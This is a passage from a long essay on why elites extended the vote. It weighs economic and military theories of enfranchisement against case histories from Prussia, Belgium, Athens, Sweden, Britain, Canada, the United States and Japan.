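To apply the model, Ticchi and Vindigni infer the size of the threat from geography. Germany, with exposed borders, faced such a severe threat that its elite could offer welfare programmes instead of effective democracy. The sea protected Britain and the United States, which put them in the middle range. Latin America and Africa fought only limited wars in the twentieth century, so their elites made neither concession. But Ticchi and Vindigni never measure the threat, so they can place a country in whichever range fits its history. Even so, France is hard to fit, because it shared a border with Germany and suffered a German invasion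 in 1870, yet kept the universal male suffrage it had introduced in 1848.

Britain's reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 didn't follow mass wars, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that fear of revolution and conflict within the elite explain them better than their own model does. They extend the model to women by counting work on the home front as "military effort", so women who replaced conscripted men in factories could earn the vote in the same way as soldiers.

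It would count against the theory if elites granted the vote after mass wars even when they had no reason to expect another war. Any statistical test also depends on the order of events. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski checked whether armies grew in the year after a suffrage extension and found no relationship. But he was testing an earlier version of the theory, and in the 2008 model the vote comes after the war.

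### Public goods in place of favours

In the models so far, rulers gain from extending the vote only if the new voters have wealth, skills, a shared interest or a willingness to fight. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, describe an elite that gains simply because there are more voters. Politicians can win a small electorate by giving favours to just over half of it, but as the electorate grows, each voter's favour becomes too small to win their vote, so politicians have to compete by offering public goods that benefit everyone.

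Suppose a government has 100 to spend and there are 100 voters. It can build a water system worth 1.5 to each voter, or it can hand out the money. A candidate who promises to divide the money among 51 voters offers each of them 1.96, which they prefer to the water system. The candidate wins, even though the money is worth 100 in total and the water system is worth 150. If the electorate doubles to 200, a majority is 101 voters and the money comes to only 0.99 each, so the water system wins. In this example, promising the money to a bare majority stops winning elections once there are more than about 133 voters.

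Before the reform, a voter who didn't know whether he would be among the favoured 51 could expect 1.0 on average. After it he gets 1.5, so he gains by sharing the vote. Voters sure of their favours would lose, getting 1.5 instead of 1.96. Reform therefore passes only if most of the elite are either unsure of receiving favours or already excluded from them. Lizzeri and Persico show that, under their assumptions, a majority of the elite supports extending the vote even without a threat.

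They argue that public spending and political competition in nineteenth-century Britain changed in the way their theory predicts. For example, spending on public health rose after suffrage reforms. This fits the theory, but reformers could have had other motives, and the growing cities that needed clean water also had more workers demanding the vote. *Conquered or Granted?* objects more generally that spending may rise after a reform without the reform having caused it. A clearer test would be whether the politicians who voted for reform came from the part of the elite that received few favours. If the main beneficiaries of patronage led the campaign for reform, that would count strongly against the theory.

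### Extending the vote in steps

*Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) models the extension of the vote one group at a time, as happened in countries such as Britain, which all-or-nothing models don't explain. In each period, the current voters choose a policy and who can vote in the next period. The median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by wealth or opinion, decides both. Everyone, with or without the vote, also decides how much effort to put into something that affects other people, such as work, a public project or a revolt.

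The main result is that the median voter extends the vote if and only if doing so changes other people's behaviour in a way that benefits the median voter overall. Disagreement over policy is not enough. For example, if a country is divided over subsidies for a state church but nobody's churchgoing affects anyone else, those who control the subsidies have no reason to share power.

In one of Jack and Lagunoff's examples, landowners pay a tax for a public good that also depends on voluntary effort. People put in more effort when the tax is higher. A rich landowner therefore wants to commit to a high tax, but prefers a low one when the time comes to set it. He can solve this by enlarging the electorate so that the next median voter has less land and wants a higher tax. That voter then faces the same problem and enlarges the electorate again.

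In this example, each new median voter owns a fixed fraction of the previous one's land, until everyone can vote. If the fraction were a half, the median voter's holding might fall from 16 acres to 8, then 4, then 2. The number of people who gain the vote at each step depends on how many own holdings of each size, so reforms can differ greatly in size even though the fraction stays the same. Voters also know that later voters may extend the vote further than they would like, so they are more cautious than they would be if they could fix the electorate permanently.

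In a version with a threat of revolt, nobles control the vote, and landless peasants may try to seize the income from the nobles' land. If the median voter owns more land than the average for the whole population, he responds to the threat by extending the vote to poorer nobles rather than to the peasants. The poorer nobles set a higher tax to pay for transfers, and the peasants put less effort into revolt. Something similar may have happened in Britain in 1832, when unrest among workers preceded a reform that mainly benefited people with property.

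Jack and Lagunoff present their result as a common explanation for reforms driven by outside threats and by conflict within the elite. It is broad enough to fit almost any reform after the fact, since new voters nearly always do something that affects the old ones. Refuting it would require a case in which the old voters had nothing to gain from any change in the new voters' behaviour. Lizzeri and Persico's model is such a case in theory, because the elite gains from a change in politicians' promises even if citizens behave as before. The two results are compatible because competing parties, rather than a median voter, set policy in Lizzeri and Persico's model.

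### Whether the elite could take the vote back

Most of these models cover only how people gain the vote. Jack and Lagunoff assume that the electorate can't shrink, and they don't model how a state enforces voting rights. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite can't regain power after granting democracy, even by a coup.

That assumption is essential to their argument. In the example with a 45 percent loss, the elite loses 6.0 under democracy, but in stable peace its expected loss from defeat in the next war is only 3.8. An elite that could take the vote back would do so once peace became stable. Soldiers who foresaw this would have no more reason to trust a promise of the vote than a promise of money. The model therefore explains why an elite might grant a permanent right to vote, but it does not explain what makes that right permanent.

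In another model, a king bargains with merchants only because he needs their money, so he has less reason to listen to them once he finds other revenue. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, a party can also win by disenfranchising its opponents' supporters, so a group could lose the vote when its opponents take office. An elite that values public goods, by contrast, has reason to keep a large electorate even if it no longer needs the new voters as workers or soldiers.

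| Model | Who decides | What earns people the vote | Does it cover losing the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and Lien | A ruler who needs revenue | Taxable wealth that is easy to move or hide (earns influence over policy, not necessarily a vote) | Not directly; influence should fall if the ruler finds other revenue |
| Ansell and Samuels | The old elite, under pressure from new groups | Rising income and the means to challenge the state | Not in the core argument |
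| Bourguignon and Verdier | An educated elite | Education that makes the economy more productive | No; people can't lose their education |
| Llavador and Oxoby | The party in government | An economic interest shared with that party | Yes; parties can also remove voters |
| Ticchi and Vindigni | An elite with a mass army | Willingness to fight hard | No; the model rules it out |
| Lizzeri and Persico | A majority of the existing voters | Numbers large enough to make favours ineffective | Not directly; the elite would lose public goods by shrinking the electorate |
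| Jack and Lagunoff | The current median voter | Effects on how other people behave | No; the model rules it out |

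## Case histories of groups with economic influence

### Votes in proportion to tax

Many nineteenth-century electoral laws tied the vote to wealth, usually by setting a threshold. In Belgium, men could vote for parliament only if they paid a set amount of direct tax, and The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported in April 1893 that only about 150,000 people qualified, or 20 in every thousand. Prussia let most men aged 24 or over vote, but its three-class system gave more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax.

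In a single ward the first class could be just one or two men. Becker and Hornung describe a ward in the Pomeranian county of Belgard:

| Class | Voters | Direct tax paid, in thalers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 364 and 237 |
| Second | 2 | 213 and 189 |
| Third | 160 | 102 from the richest man, 396 from the other 159 together |

The cut-offs between voting classes were set locally, so the tax needed to enter the first class ranged from 7 to 12,496 thalers, with an average of 56. In one Rhineland ward in 1861, three men tied as the highest taxpayers at 270 thalers each. Two of them made up the first class, and the third was placed in the second class with ten poorer men. A first-class vote in this ward counted 80 times as much as a third-class vote.

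Landowners filled the top classes when the system began. As industry grew, factory owners paid a rising share of the tax and displaced many landowners in industrial regions, without any change in the law. Becker and Hornung examine five important votes in the Prussian parliament, including one in 1899 in which conservatives defeated a proposed canal that would have brought in cheap American grain. They estimate that if voting power had been more unequal by one standard deviation, members would have been up to 20 percent more likely to vote with the liberals, whose side industrialists generally favoured. That would have reversed two of the three votes the liberals lost.

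Most poorer voters in Prussia did not vote. In 1913 turnout was 51.4 percent in the first class, which held the richest taxpayers, and 29.9 percent in the third, which held the poorest, according to the encyclopedia article *Prussian three-class franchise*. Turnout in the Reichstag election a year earlier had been about 85 percent. The historian Thomas Kühne doubts that the low turnout was a protest, and in many districts everyone knew the winner in advance.

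Prussia's three-class voting system shows that taxpayers had influence, but not that they won it by bargaining. In November 1848 the Prussian National Assembly called on people to stop paying taxes, but the attempt failed. The king dissolved the Assembly within weeks and imposed his own constitution. In 1849 he introduced three-class voting, which gave the rich extra votes, because he wanted a reliable parliament.

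Landowners were also the system's most stubborn defenders. Becker and Hornung cite Daniel Ziblatt's study of a failed attempt to abolish it in 1912, which found that members from districts where a few people owned most of the land were more likely to vote to keep it. Income inequality made no such difference.

### Organised workers and their allies

Landowners' resistance is central to *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), a comparison of Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean by Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens. They argue that capitalism led to democracy by changing the balance of power between classes, even though capitalists seldom wanted workers to vote. Industry made it easier for workers to form unions and parties, and it weakened landowners who depended on cheap, tied labour. In their account, the organised working class was the most consistent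 supporter of a wide suffrage, but it usually needed allies in the middle class or among small farmers to win.

In *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999), Ruth Berins Collier compares which groups took part in episodes of democratization in Western Europe and South America. She finds that labour had little or no role in many of the earlier reforms, such as those in Switzerland in 1848 and Argentina in 1912. Liberals or governing parties led these reforms out of conviction or to gain support. In other cases, workers' parties worked with politicians already in parliament to bring about reform. But she gives labour more credit for the transitions of the 1970s and 1980s than most scholars had.

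The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Politicians may extend the vote before workers demand it because they expect the demand, and under Collier's method, the politicians would get credit for that reform. But if every reform led by an elite counts as a response to expected pressure from workers, no case could count against the working-class explanation. Cases in which workers went on strike to get the vote are more informative.

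### Three general strikes in Belgium

Belgian workers held three such strikes in twenty years. Before that, a wave of strikes and riots in 1886 had won them concessions, but not the vote. *The Transforming Impact of Collective Action* describes how the conservative elite responded with conciliatory gestures that led to a programme of social reform. In May 1891 more than 100,000 workers went on strike, and parliament agreed to consider changing the constitution.

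On 11 April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work. Strikers blocked streets and some destroyed property, while police with sabres charged demonstrators. On 17 April Paul Janson, a radical member of parliament, met the party's leaders, who agreed to end the strike if parliament abolished the tax threshold for voting. Parliament did so the next day, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, an archive of protest campaigns.

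Under the new rules every man over 25 had a vote, but richer and better-educated men had more. According to The Spectator, a married man of 35 who paid 5 francs in direct tax had a second vote, and so did a man of 25 with enough property. Men who had higher educational certificates or had held important posts had two extra votes, and nobody could have more than three in total. The electorate grew tenfold, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Why did Belgium adopt proportional representation?*, and voters elected 28 Socialists the following year.

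The Socialists then campaigned to end the extra votes. In April 1902 miners began a strike that the party's leaders had tried to delay, and more than 300,000 workers eventually joined it. On 18 April parliament rejected reform. That night the civil guard shot and killed six demonstrators in Leuven, and the party called off the strike without winning any concessions.

The party spent ten months preparing for the next strike. Workers saved money and sent many of their children to stay abroad. The strike began on 14 April 1913 with nearly 300,000 people and grew to over 400,000 within days. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913* estimates that half of the 700,000 workers in large-scale industry took part. But the railways, trams, gas and electricity kept running, so the country could meet its immediate needs. After about ten days,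 the party accepted a promise that a commission of inquiry could discuss the parliamentary vote.

| Strike | Demand | Strikers | Strikers killed | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Votes for all men | About 200,000 | 13 | All men over 25 can vote, some with extra votes |
| 1902 | One vote per man | 300,000 to 350,000 | 12 | None |
| 1913 | One vote per man | Over 400,000 | None reported | A commission of inquiry |

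The database scores the 1913 strike five out of six for achieving its demands, partly because Belgium adopted equal male suffrage after the First World War. *The Result of the Belgian Mass Strikes*, a socialist critique from the time, concludes that the strike achieved basically nothing. The critique is more accurate about the immediate result. Four years of German occupation came between the strike and the reform of 1919, so it's hard to say how much the strike contributed to the reform.

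The smallest strike won the most, so the number of strikers alone doesn't explain the outcomes. In 1893 the strikers accepted a compromise that kept extra votes for property owners. In 1902 they asked for those extra votes to be abolished. The encyclopedia article *Belgian general strike of 1913* attributes the 1902 failure partly to a consensus between Catholics and Liberals. By 1913 some leading Liberals, including the businessmen Émile Francqui and Raoul Warocqué, were helping to pay for the strike because they saw equal votes as the only way to end Catholic rule. This fits Collier's emphasis on mixed coalitions, but the politicians would have had much less to negotiate over without the strikes.

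The strikes also offer evidence on whether elites feared lost production or an uprising. The peaceful strike of 1913 cost 10 to 12 million francs in lost wages, but parliament conceded only an inquiry. The violent strike of 1893 led to a constitutional change within a week. This suggests that elites feared an uprising, although violence didn't help in 1902, when the government was willing to use troops.

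Women worked in the textile mills and joined Belgium's 1902 general strike, but the Socialists had already agreed to drop women's suffrage in return for an alliance with the Liberals. Both parties feared that women would vote for the Catholics, according to the Canon van Vlaanderen, a Flemish history project. Only a limited number of women gained the parliamentary vote in 1919, and the rest gained it in 1948. Women's labour had strengthened the campaign, but women could not make its leaders bargain for them.

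### Settlers who could choose where to live

Workers who have not yet arrived can apply economic pressure without striking, by staying away. In *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (2005), Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff use this to explain why the United States and Canada had a much wider suffrage than Latin America. They argue that places with plenty of land and few workers had to offer good terms to attract settlers. In the United States, the new western states generally let all white men vote, while several of the older states kept property or tax requirements. In much of Latin America, a small elite held the land and could draw on a large Native or enslaved workforce, so it had less reason to share power. Several countries there denied the vote to people who couldn't read, and Brazil did so until 1985.

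In *Destined for Democracy?* (2017), Elena Nikolova tests a similar argument on the thirteen British colonies that became the United States. Landowners could promise good treatment to people in England, but settlers had little protection once they had crossed the Atlantic. Nikolova argues that an elected assembly made such promises credible, because settlers would later have a say in the colony's laws. She finds that colonies that relied on white migrants had better representative institutions than colonies that relied on enslaved people, even after she accounts for inequality and the colonies' initial conditions.

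Her work with Milena Nikolova on Virginia suggests that the effect could be reversed. Virginia had broad voting rights when planters needed English servants to grow tobacco, and restricted them as planters needed fewer servants and turned to enslaved Africans. The timing fits only roughly, because the assembly limited the vote to landowners and householders in 1670, when enslaved people were still a small minority of the colony's workers. The Nikolovas also attribute the change to shifting political coalitions, which may explain why it came so early.

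Scarcity may also have helped some women gain voting rights. Wyoming Territory, which had about six men for every woman, gave women the vote in 1869. Some supporters of the law hoped it would attract female settlers, but they also had other motives, including publicity and party advantage.

Argentina is harder to fit into this account. By 1914 about 30 percent of its population was foreign-born, but few immigrants had become citizens and the rest could not vote in national elections. Wages were high enough to attract them without the vote. Employers who need migrants have to offer something better than they have at home, but that can be higher pay rather than political rights.

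### Better-paid workers and less fearful owners

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that how much owners had to fear from conceding workers' demands depended on the kind of labour that industry used.

The first factories replaced craftsmen with machines and unskilled workers. In American manufacturing, the skilled share of the workforce fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. British workers' share of national income dropped from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent in 1845, and life expectancy in industrial towns declined. Owners saw universal suffrage as a threat to their property because there were so many poor people and so much wealth to redistribute.

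Electric motors and the assembly line changed this. Factories needed people who could read instructions and install or repair machines, and large companies hired many clerks and managers. In the American iron and steel industry, the share of common labourers halved between 1910 and 1931. Average annual pay in the car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. In England and Wales, the richest tenth's share of all income fell from almost half in 1914 to less than 30 percent by the late 1960s.

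Boix gives two reasons why owners then accepted democracy. Workers who were doing well had less reason to demand high taxes that might slow growth. Owners had also become much richer, so losing some income mattered less to them than it would have to a poorer elite. He supports this with data for countries around the world from 1900 to 2017. Democracy is more common in richer, more equal countries, even after he allows for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries in a given year. Inequality also reduces the chances of democracy less in rich countries.

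The timing is a problem if the theory is meant to explain how workers first won the vote. France adopted universal male suffrage in 1848, and Belgium let all men over 25 vote in 1893, both before the assembly line existed. Much of the fall in inequality came after workers could vote, and their votes probably caused some of it. Prussia is a counterexample here too, because its workforce was educated but its votes did not count equally.

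The theory is better at explaining why democracy lasted. By Boix's count, 28 countries had universal male suffrage and competitive elections after the First World War, but only 13 did by 1940. After 1945, democracy in Western Europe was much more stable. But skills can't be the whole explanation, because, as Boix himself notes, European industry in the late 1940s was not very different from industry in the 1920s. He attributes part of this stability to agreements in which labour limited its demands and capital accepted democracy.

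### People whose labour was essential and who had no rights

Economic usefulness was not enough to earn enslaved people in the American South the vote or any other political right. In 1860 there were almost four million of them, and cotton, which most of the South's plantations depended on, made up more than half of American exports. Their numbers added to their owners' power, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives.

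The value of enslaved people's work gave owners a reason to keep them in slavery. An employer who depends on free workers has to persuade them to stay, but an owner could use violence and have the law return people who escaped. Enslaved people still resisted, sometimes by stopping work together. In Jamaica at the end of 1831, a strike for wages turned into a revolt by tens of thousands of people. The authorities crushed it and executed hundreds. The revolt strengthened the case for abolition in Britain, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. Jamaica did not have universal suffrage until 1944.

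During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to the Union army's lines. They could now withdraw their labour from their owners and offer their service to the Union, though their labour was no more valuable than before. Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870, but southern states later took it from most of them in practice.

Quamrul Ashraf and colleagues (2017), cited by Becker and Hornung, argue that owners of capital in industrialising Prussia supported greater freedom for workers because free people worked harder. That would explain support for ending serfdom but not for extending the vote, because employers can profit from free workers who cannot vote.

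### When scarcity brought freedom and when it brought coercion

The settlers' case suggests that scarce workers get better terms. The economist Evsey Domar reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If anyone can farm empty land, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could earn on his own farm, so the landlord has no income from his estate. Landlords can solve this by getting the state to tie peasants to the land. Domar had Russia in mind, where the state conquered vast farmland and, as peasants moved away, bound them more tightly to their lords. The law code of 1649 removed the time limit for lords to recover runaway peasants.

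Domar thought scarce labour led to serfdom only where the government helped landlords. He recognised that Western Europe after the Black Death was a difficult case for his theory. The plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's population around 1350, which made labour scarce almost everywhere. English landowners tried coercion, and a law of 1351 set wages at pre-plague levels and punished workers who left their employers early. But lords competed for tenants, peasants moved away, and serfdom had almost disappeared in England by about 1500. In Poland, Brandenburg and other parts of Eastern Europe, lords later imposed heavier labour duties and restricted peasants' movement.

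Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain how scarcity could have both effects in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can pay for guards or other means of force, which make it more costly for a worker to refuse his terms. Force lets the employer pay less for a given amount of effort, so it is worth more to him when he wants people to work hard. A shortage of labour changes his calculation in two ways:

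- It raises the price of what workers produce, so the employer wants more effort and has more reason to use force.
- It improves the worker's alternatives, such as a job in a town or a tenancy with another lord. Effort then costs the employer more, so he asks for less of it and has less reason to use force.

In a simple version of the model, coercion increases with the gap between the value of a worker's output and that of his best alternative. Suppose the output is worth 10 and the alternative 4, a gap of 6. A plague then raises the value of the output to 14. If the alternative rises only to 5, because there are few towns and lords return each other's runaways, the gap grows to 9 and coercion increases. If the alternative rises to 10, the gap shrinks to 4 and coercion falls.

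The model gives a plausible account of why Western and Eastern Europe diverged. Western Europe had more towns where a runaway could find work, while eastern lords had few towns competing with them for workers and often controlled the local courts. But nobody has measured peasants' alternatives in 1350 well enough to show that the model would have predicted the outcome. Eastern serfdom also tightened over two or three centuries, and growing grain exports to Western Europe probably contributed.

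The same reasoning helps explain why labour scarcity led to votes for some people and slavery for others in colonial America. Planters needed workers from both Europe and Africa. Most Europeans could choose to stay at home, so colonies had to offer them a reason to come, while slave traders brought Africans by force.

Being able to leave did not guarantee the vote either. For centuries before most of them could vote, English farm workers were free to change employers and did so to seek better wages. Parliament did not need to compete for them as colonial assemblies competed for settlers. They formed their first national union in 1872 and campaigned for the vote, which many of them won in 1884. By then employers had greatly weakened the union with a lockout, so the farm workers also needed a Liberal government that expected to gain from their votes.

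## Case histories of soldiers and wartime reform

Soldiers can be harder to replace than farm workers, because a government in a long war may run out of men. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that differences in wealth, status and political rights between the top and bottom of a society are smaller when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. He called this share the military participation ratio. Rulers who need most men to fight have to keep them reasonably content, and have also trained and armed people who could turn on them, whereas rulers who rely on a few expensive warriors can neglect everyone else.

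Andreski put soldiers ahead of taxpayers and workers because he regarded economic power as derivative and only the ability to compel people by force as fundamental. This account comes from Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of the book.

### Conscripts without votes

One objection is that autocracies conscripted people too. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) dates the start of universal conscription in the great powers, defined as conscription where the law gave property owners no exemption and nobody could pay for a substitute. The table lists these dates beside the year in which all or nearly all men could first vote for a national parliament.

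| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men | Years from conscription to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | 1867 (North German parliament) | 54 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 |
| France | 1905 (briefly in 1793–94) | 1848 | The vote came first |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 2 |

Only Italy and Britain fit a simple exchange of service for votes. Italy's 1912 law made the exchange explicit. A man who couldn't read got the vote at 21 if he had done his military service, and otherwise at 30.

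Andreski was writing about inequality in general, so the long gaps between military service and voting rights are a bigger problem for people who use his work to explain suffrage than for his own argument. When Japan's government announced conscription in 1872, it presented the change as a way to make samurai and commoners equal and did not mention elections. Onorato and colleagues point out that men who fought for China's People's Liberation Army in the 1940s did so after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. They gained equality with their neighbours but not competitive elections. Andreski also thought that larger armed forces tend to concentrate authority, so a mass army might reduce the differences among a ruler's subjects while making the ruler stronger.

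Yagil Levy, who studies the politics of military service, tries to explain why the rewards for serving vary. He argues that groups differ in how well they can convert service into rights in civilian life. The participation ratio is only one of five factors in his account.

### The rowers of Athens

The idea that fighters deserve political power is much older than conscription. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a pamphlet from the fifth century BC whose author disliked democracy, concedes that the poor are right to have more than the rich because "it is the people who man the ships". Scholars once attributed the pamphlet to Xenophon and now usually call its unknown author the Old Oligarch.

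Athens's main warship, the trireme, needed a crew of about 200. Athens had roughly 200 ships when it fought the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC, so crewing them all took about 40,000 men. Rich citizens served as cavalry or as hoplites, infantry who bought their own armour. The poorest citizens, who could not afford a horse or armour, could serve as rowers.

Poor Athenians gained political influence by rowing in the city's fleet, but they could probably already vote in the assembly before the fleet was large. In the decades after the battle of Salamis, Athens took powers away from an aristocratic council and began to pay jurors, so that men who worked for a living could afford to serve. The *Athenian Constitution* attributed to Aristotle links these changes to sea power, which it describes as giving the poor the confidence to take more control of the government.

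In 411 BC, two years after Athens lost a huge fleet in Sicily, oligarchs seized power. They persuaded the assembly to limit political rights to about 5,000 men with enough property to serve the state, and to stop paying most officials. In practice, a council of 400 ruled and never published the list of the 5,000.

Most of the remaining fleet was at Samos, across the Aegean. Thucydides describes how the crews there swore to uphold the democracy, deposed the generals they distrusted and elected new ones. They argued that the city had rebelled against them, since they were the larger group and had the ships needed to collect tribute from the empire. The oligarchs could not replace these men or force them to obey. After about four months, and another naval defeat close to home, the Athenians removed the council and gave power to the 5,000, now defined as men who could supply their own armour.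 This still excluded the rowers, who recovered their rights in 410, after the fleet won a major victory at Cyzicus.

The military explanation fits these events very well, but not the ones that followed. Sparta defeated Athens in 404 and allowed it to keep only twelve ships. A Spartan-backed regime restricted citizenship to 3,000 men. Its opponents beat it in street fighting the following year and restored the democracy, although Athens now had almost no use for rowers. The politician Phormisius then proposed limiting political rights to landowners, which would have excluded about 5,000 citizens. Lysias argued in a speech that the plan would deprive the city of men it needed for its defense. The proposal failed.

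Poor Athenians lost their political rights in 322 BC. Athens had led a Greek revolt against Macedon after the death of Alexander the Great, and its fleet and army were both defeated. Antipater, the Macedonian commander, put a garrison in the harbour and restricted citizenship to men with at least 2,000 drachmas of property. According to Plutarch's *Phocion* (translated 1919), more than 12,000 men lost the vote, and some of them left for Thrace, where Antipater gave them land.

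The ancient figures conflict. In the manuscripts of Diodorus, another ancient historian, 22,000 men lost their rights and about 9,000 kept them. Many editors change the 22,000 to 12,000 to match Plutarch's figure. Claude Mossé accordingly puts the total at probably 21,000 citizens, of whom Antipater excluded 57 percent. *Studies in the Population of Aigina, Athens and Eretria* (Hansen 2006) defends a total of about 30,000, which agrees with Diodorus's unaltered text and implies that Antipater excluded around 70 percent.

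Antipater, the Macedonian victor, took the vote from poor Athenians. According to Diodorus, he saw them as troublemakers who wanted war. On that account, they lost their rights because they might fight again, not because Athens no longer needed them at sea. Rival Macedonian commanders restored the democracy in 318, replaced it a year later with a regime that had a lower property requirement than Antipater's, and restored it again in 307.

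Most of the slaves and foreigners who rowed for Greek cities got no political rights. Hansen writes that few historians now doubt that slaves made up a significant fraction of Greek rowers, and that cities such as Athens also hired foreigners. The main exception came in 406 BC, when Athens was so short of crews that it put slaves on its ships, then freed those who had won the battle of Arginusae and gave them a form of citizenship. Slaves gained political rights through service only when the city was desperate, whereas poor citizens already had an assembly where they could claim their reward.

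### Sweden's conscripts and its conservatives

Historians often make a similar claim about modern wars. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Harold James writes that both world wars extended the franchise because soldiers and their families "needed to be rewarded for their sacrifices". Sweden had been at peace since 1814, so it offers a way to examine the effect of conscription without that of war.

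Until 1901 Sweden's army consisted mainly of professional soldiers whom farmers supported with cottages and plots of land. Young men also had to train, but for most of the nineteenth century their training lasted only a few weeks. In 1901 parliament, worried about Russia, replaced this system with conscription and raised the training period for infantry to 240 days. Most conscripts could not vote, because voters had to own property or have a fairly high income.

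Campaigners for suffrage at once linked military service to the vote, with the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". A government bill of 1902 would have given the vote to men who had paid their taxes and completed their military service, with a second vote for married or older men. While parliament debated the bill in May, more than 100,000 workers went on strike for three days to demand equal votes. Parliament rejected the bill but asked for a new one.

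In Sweden, a Liberal government tried to extend the vote in 1906, but its bill failed in the upper house. The next year Arvid Lindman, a Conservative prime minister, succeeded with a bill that gave the vote to nearly all men from the age of 24. It also introduced proportional representation, which would keep his party from being wiped out when workers began to vote. Swedish law required parliament to vote again after an election, so the reform became final in 1909. The electorate roughly doubled, to about 19 percent of the population. Men who had failed to complete their military service still could not vote until parliament removed that rule in the 1920s.

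Conscription probably explains why Swedish elites found it so hard to defend the old rules after 1901. Party advantage is the better explanation for the terms of the reform, which conscription doesn't explain. The strike may have added urgency, but Lindman's bill came five years later.

### Britain and Canada during the First World War

Britain's 1918 reform began with an administrative problem. A man normally had to live at the same address for a year to be on the electoral register, so millions of soldiers and munitions workers stopped qualifying when they moved to where the government needed them. Many others had never qualified. Once conscription began in 1916, politicians of every party were embarrassed by the prospect of an election in which conscripts could not vote.

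An all-party conference from both houses of Parliament met from October 1916 to January 1917 and recommended votes for almost all men and for some women. George Cave, the home secretary, told the Commons in May 1917 that the war had brought the classes closer together and made it impossible to revive "the old class feeling" that had kept so many people from voting. The bill passed its main Commons vote by 329 to 40. The electorate grew from about 8 million to more than 21 million.

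The conference reported six weeks before the tsar fell, which is evidence against fear of revolution as the original motive. Such fear may have helped the bill through parliament, since about 200,000 engineering workers were on strike in the month Cave spoke. The parties also bargained over the details. The Conservatives got constituencies redrawn and kept a second vote for some business owners and graduates.

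Even so, military service explains the timing better than either rival explanation does, though it explains the scope less well. The government never enforced conscription in Ireland, where about 200,000 men volunteered, yet Irish men got the vote on the same terms as men in Britain. Parliament gave the vote to a whole class of people, many of whom had not fought.

In Canada, party advantage was much more open. Robert Borden's government introduced conscription in August 1917, against strong opposition in Quebec, and faced an election in December. In September it passed two laws that changed who could vote:

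- The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone in the forces, whatever their age or sex, including Indigenous soldiers who could not vote at home. Soldiers abroad could vote simply for or against the government, and some of these votes could then go to constituencies where the soldiers had never lived.
- The Wartime Elections Act gave the vote to wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men serving overseas. It took the vote from conscientious objectors and from most citizens born in enemy countries who had become Canadian since 1902.

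Arthur Meighen, the minister who drafted much of this legislation, had told Borden a year earlier that it would be "a splendid stroke" to take the vote from men of doubtful loyalty and give it to patriotic women. Borden won 153 of 235 seats, and more than nine in ten soldiers voted for his side.

Service decided who qualified under these laws, but the government chose that test because it expected soldiers and their families to support conscription. Canada also shows that a wartime government can take the vote from some people as easily as it gives it to others. Giving soldiers the vote did not quickly lead to votes for the groups they came from. British Columbia's legislature let Japanese Canadian veterans vote in 1931, by a majority of one, but other Japanese Canadians there had to wait until 1949. Until 1960, most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections without giving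 up their legal status.

### The American voting age

In November 1942 the United States lowered the minimum age for conscription to 18, while the voting age in almost every state was 21. Jennings Randolph, a congressman from West Virginia, proposed a constitutional amendment that year to let 18-year-olds vote, and "old enough to fight, old enough to vote" became a popular slogan. Georgia lowered its voting age in 1943. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to give people who could be called up to fight a say in the politics behind the call-up, but the proposal fell five votes short in the Senate.

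In 1970, during the Vietnam War, the US Congress passed an ordinary law lowering the voting age from 21 to 18. The Supreme Court upheld it only for federal elections, so most states would have had to run separate registers for voters under 21. A constitutional amendment then passed the Senate by 94 to 0 and the House by 401 to 19, and enough states ratified it within about 100 days. It gave the vote to roughly 11 million people in July 1971.

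The argument from service was just as strong in 1942, when far more young men were fighting, so it can't explain why reform took 29 years. Protest better explains the delay. By the late 1960s students were occupying campuses and resisting conscription, and a presidential commission on violence had recommended lowering the voting age to bring young people into conventional politics. The court's ruling then gave state governments a practical reason to act quickly. The amendment also covered women, whom the country had never conscripted.

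### Japan and the colonies

Japan, with a 52-year gap between conscription and male suffrage, is the clearest counterexample among the great powers. The government introduced conscription in 1873, though at first a man could buy an exemption for 270 yen. When parliamentary elections began in 1890, a tax requirement limited the vote to about 1 percent of the population. Japan fought China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. More than a million men served in the second war and over 80,000 died, but parliament did not give the survivors the vote. A bill for male suffrage passed the lower house in 1911, but the aristocratic upper house rejected it.

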